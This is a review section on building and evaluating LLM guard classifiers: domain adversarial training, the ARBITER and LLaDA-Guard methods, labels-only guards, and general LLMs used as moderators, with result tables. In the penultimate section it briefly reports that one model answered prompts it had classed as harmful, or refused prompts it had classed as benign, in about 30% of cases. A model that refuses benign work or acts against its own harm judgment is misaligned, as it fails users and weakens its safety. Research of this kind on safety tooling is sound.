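A classifier can learn features of a source that have nothing to do with harm. One of OpenAI's models gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets. Markov and colleagues tried to prevent this with domain adversarial training, which works as follows:

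1. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, from which the classifier predicts harm.
2. A second network, the critic, gives each list a score. It learns to make its average score for public texts differ as much as possible from its average score for live traffic.
3. The encoder learns to help the classifier while keeping the critic's two averages close together.

The encoder and the classifier minimise

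classification loss + 0.01 × |average critic score on public texts − average critic score on live traffic|,

while the critic tries to make the second term larger. If the encoder kept track of "#", for example, the critic could use it to tell tweets from chatbot traffic, and the loss would rise. The method needs texts from live traffic but no labels for them. The team used 100,000.

The table shows AUPRC on live traffic, averaged over OpenAI's eight categories. Each row adds to the training data of the row above.

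| Labelled training data | Ordinary training | Domain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public texts | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Plus 60,000 texts from live traffic | 0.71 | 0.73 |

With only public training data, domain adversarial training raised average AUPRC by about 15 points, and AUPRC for self-harm rose from 0.063 to 0.281. Adding labelled live traffic to the training data helped far more, and domain adversarial training then made little further difference. However, live traffic was no longer a held-out source once the model had trained on it.

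The method can also worsen performance. When the training data included labelled traffic, the method lowered AUPRC for hate from 0.843 to 0.818. Markov and colleagues suspect that the encoder found no representation that worked very well for both sources. Different base rates may also contribute. If harm is more common in public texts than in traffic, some of what distinguishes the two sources is real evidence of harm.

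### Arguing for both labels

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, argue that developers usually train such models on reasoning that supports a label chosen in advance. Their guard model, ARBITER, considers both labels. It judges only prompts, in four steps:

1. It writes a short argument that the prompt is safe.
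2. It writes a short argument that the prompt is unsafe.
3. It compares the two.
4. It names the stronger argument and gives the final label. If the label is "unsafe", it also lists the words that make the prompt unsafe.

For "How do I kill the wasps under my roof?", the first argument might be about pest control and the second about the word "kill". Each argument is limited to 24 tokens, and the comparison to 40. The base model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, generated the reasoning for its own training examples, so the team did not need a larger teacher model.

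ARBITER also uses a new training loss. Ordinary training averages the error over every token of the output, so a one-token label in a 100-token output gets 1% of the weight. Islam and colleagues average the error separately for the reasoning, the label and the other parts, then combine these averages with fixed weights. The label gets about a third of the total weight, however long the reasoning is.

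The team trained a separate version of ARBITER on each of Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, and tested each version on the other two datasets. ARBITER had the highest F1 among models trained on the same data in five of these six tests, but four of the six compared it only with two small encoders from earlier work by Islam and Surdeanu. The two tests between Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix included stronger models. ARBITER came first when trained on Aegis 2.0 and tested on WildGuardMix (84.2, against 83.4 for the next best), but fifth of six when trained on WildGuardMix and tested on Aegis 2.0 (81.9, against 83.8 for the best).

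A second experiment is more informative because it keeps the base model and data the same. The table shows F1 on held-out datasets with and without reasoning. ARBITER's scores here differ slightly from those above, which are averages of three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | No reasoning, ordinary loss | Both arguments, ordinary loss | ARBITER (both arguments, new loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
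| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | 82.8 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.5 | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| WildGuardMix | Aegis 2.0 | 81.7 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 71.9 | 49.9 | 68.8 |
| ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | 73.7 | 71.6 | 80.1 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 70.3 | 76.0 | 73.9 |
| Average | | 75.3 | 71.3 | 76.8 |

With the ordinary loss, adding the two arguments lowered F1 in five of the six tests. The new loss more than made up for this on average, so ARBITER's result depends on it. The team did not train a model with the new loss but no reasoning. Such a model might match or beat ARBITER, so we can't tell whether the reasoning helps.

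There is stronger evidence that two arguments work better than one line of reasoning. When both were trained with the new loss, ARBITER beat a model with ordinary reasoning in all six tests, by an average of 1.7 points.

ARBITER beats the model without reasoning by an average of 1.5 points on the six held-out tests and 1.7 points on the datasets used in training. It therefore seems to be a slightly better classifier overall, but no better at maintaining its performance when the source changes. It did worse than the model without reasoning when trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat, the test closest to moving from synthetic prompts to real users.

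Two people checked 200 of ARBITER's outputs and found that the written comparison agreed with the final label in about 85% of them. ARBITER takes about 0.66 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a model without reasoning.

### Removing the reasoning

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) makes a simpler comparison between two copies of a model, one trained to write the reasoning and then the labels, and the other trained to write only the labels. Everything else stayed the same. The 127,465 training examples came from GuardReasoner, an existing family of reasoning guard models, and include both labels and written reasoning. The labels cover harm in the prompt, harm in the response and refusal, and the headline score is the average F1 across the three tasks.

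| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| T5-base | 0.22 billion | 73.0 | 80.0 |
| LeanGuard | 0.395 billion | not applicable | 82.9 |

Reasoning made no difference to the Llama model and lowered T5's score by 7 points. LeanGuard is an encoder, a model that reads the whole text at once and outputs only labels. It scored slightly higher than the published GuardReasoner models with 1 billion parameters (82.1) and 3 billion (82.5), using roughly a hundredth of the computation of the smaller one. The encoder is also newer than the models GuardReasoner was built on, so this comparison shows that a small classifier can be good enough but doesn't show that its design is better.

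Na's comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than the ARBITER experiment does, but it provides weaker evidence about transfer. According to Islam and colleagues, GuardReasoner's training data draws on ToxicChat, Aegis and WildGuardMix. At least five of Na's thirteen test sets come from those sources, so the headline score combines results on data from the training sources and held-out data. The largest models in Na's comparison had 3 billion parameters, and reasoning may help larger models more.

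Neither study found that training a guard model with the ordinary loss to write reasoning helped on average. They leave open whether ARBITER's combination of two arguments and a new loss would beat a labels-only model trained with equal care on the same data.

Na suggests that reasoning doesn't help because the guard model's verdict is already fixed before it generates any reasoning. When the model generated new reasoning for the same inputs, taking a majority vote changed only 5% of the verdicts. This is weak evidence, because the model could reach the same verdict each time even if it depended on the reasoning. A probe of the model's internal activations is more relevant. Its average estimated probability of harm was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict, but an average can stay level while individual verdicts change.

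Reasoning also seems to make it harder to set a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful texts and the reasoning model caught 10.1%. The reasoning model's scores were mostly close to 0 or 1. Ovalle and colleagues saw the same pattern in general models that reason first.

Reversing 30% of LeanGuard's training labels lowered its score only from 83.0 to 80.6. Na did not train a reasoning model on the same wrong labels, so this result doesn't show that LeanGuard tolerates them because it leaves out reasoning.

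### Which label better explains the text?

Most guard models learn to predict a label from a text. LLaDA-Guard, by Lek and colleagues, instead estimates how likely the text would be under each label. Its score is

s = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe).

For prompt classification, the text is the prompt and there is no context. For response classification, the text is the response and the context is the prompt. A positive score s means "unsafe". If the two labels are equally likely beforehand, the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e^−s).

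The underlying model, LLaDA, is a masked diffusion language model. It learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides, whereas most language models write from left to right. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the model might judge a 20-token reply in which a chatbot declines to explain how to put sand down someone's pants.

1. Hide three of the reply's tokens at random, and leave the prompt and the rest of the reply visible.
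2. Add the label "unsafe". The model gives the three hidden tokens probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.50, and their product is 0.09.
3. Replace the label with "safe". The probabilities are now 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60, and their product is 0.12.
4. Subtract the logarithms: log 0.09 − log 0.12 = −0.29. Multiply by 20/3 to scale this up from three tokens to the whole reply, which gives −1.9.
5. Repeat with two other random choices of hidden tokens. If these give −0.7 and −2.5, the average score is −1.7.

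The probability of "unsafe" is then about 0.15, so the verdict is "safe". The prompt is the same under both labels and the model does not have to predict its words, so only the words of the reply count directly towards the score.

Lek and colleagues argue that this objective discourages shortcuts. A model trained only to predict a label can succeed in training by reacting to a few alarming words, but a model that also has to predict hidden words must account for the rest of the text. They trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. One part of the training loss rewards a correct verdict, and the other rewards accurate predictions of the hidden words given the correct label.

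To measure the effect of the new score, the team also had the same trained model predict the label directly. The table shows F1 at the default threshold.

| Test set | Direct verdict | Comparison of labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 75.7 | 77.6 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI set (treated as prompts) | 73.4 | 75.1 | 1.7 |
| XSTest (prompts) | 88.6 | 88.8 | 0.2 |
| BeaverTails (responses) | 73.4 | 82.2 | 8.8 |
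| XSTest-Response (responses) | 85.1 | 92.8 | 7.7 |
| Average | 79.2 | 83.3 | 4.1 |

(The appendix with these results also lists 83.3 as LLaDA-Guard's score on BeaverTails, but this appears to be the average, entered in the wrong column.)

The gain is large for responses and small for prompts. This fits the idea that the new score keeps the prompt from dominating how a response is classified. AUPRC also rose on all five datasets, by 2.8 points on average, so the new score improved the ranking of texts as well as their classification at the threshold.

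However, the comparison unfairly favours the new objective. Lek and colleagues trained the model to predict a text from its label, then tested it on predicting a label from its text without training it to do so. With that training, it might have done much better. A fair test would train a second copy of LLaDA on the same 40,000 examples to predict the label directly.

Comparing LLaDA-Guard with NemoGuard is a rough substitute for that test, because NemoGuard gives direct verdicts and was probably trained on much the same Aegis 2.0 data. NemoGuard's average F1 on the six datasets with both labels was only 1.7 points below LLaDA-Guard's. The difference could come from the training objective, the base model or the WildGuardMix examples in LLaDA-Guard's training data.

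The base model could also explain some of LLaDA-Guard's other strengths. When Lek and colleagues added harmless filler to prompts and varied the position of the harmful part, LLaDA-Guard's F1 stayed close to its peak, while several other guard models did much worse when the harmful part came early in a long prompt. LLaDA processes text in both directions and the others process it from left to right, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the architecture.

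LLaDA-Guard processes each text six times by default, with three choices of hidden tokens under each of two labels. A guard model that gives a direct verdict typically needs one pass.

### General-purpose language models as classifiers

A general-purpose language model is trained on far more varied text than any moderation dataset contains, so it may rely less on clues specific to one source. In 2024, Rao and colleagues compared WildGuard with GPT-4, using the instructions that worked best for GPT-4. On the public benchmarks, WildGuard averaged 86.1 for prompts and 82.4 for responses, slightly ahead of GPT-4's 84.6 and 82.0. On ToxicChat, GPT-4 scored 68.3, a little below WildGuard's 70.8 but well above the 60.5 that WildGuard scored without the chat-log prompts.

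*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), from the French centre CeSIA, reports a much larger advantage for general models, which outperformed all the specialised tools in the comparison. The team gave the general models a one-line instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. These models, all from early 2025 or before, included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek V3. The test set, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions.

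Most of those tools are not guard models in the sense used here. Prompt Guard and LLM Guard, for example, had detectors for jailbreaks and similar attacks. Both missed every direct request in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware, but a jailbreak detector isn't designed to flag plainly worded requests. The team argues that an operator needs protection from both jailbreaks and direct requests. Llama Guard 4 is the more relevant comparison. It also did worse than every general model, though the team tested it only on direct prompts.

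Half of the BELLS score is for avoiding false positives on benign direct prompts, a quarter is for detecting direct harmful prompts, and a quarter is for detecting disguised ones. The score doesn't count false positives on harmless questions in jailbreak form, though some of the specialised tools routinely flagged such questions. CeSIA keeps most of the prompts private, so the systems are less likely to have been trained on them.

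A vote among GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 detected 94% of harmful prompts, compared with 90% for the best single model. The trial used only 100 prompts, harmful and benign together, so the difference is a few prompts at most. A model's classification of a prompt often did not match its response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered prompts it classified as harmful, or refused prompts it classified as benign, in about 30% of cases. Asking a model separately to classify a prompt can therefore catch harmful prompts that it would have answered.

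Results from 2026 are more mixed. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched the specialised Iris Content Guard in F1 but fell well behind it at a false-positive rate of 5%. The general models that Hu ranked varied widely.

The instruction "harmful or benign" also gives a general model no policy for subjects where definitions of harm differ, such as swearing and medical advice. The choice of policy strongly affected Mistral's scores in GuardBench.
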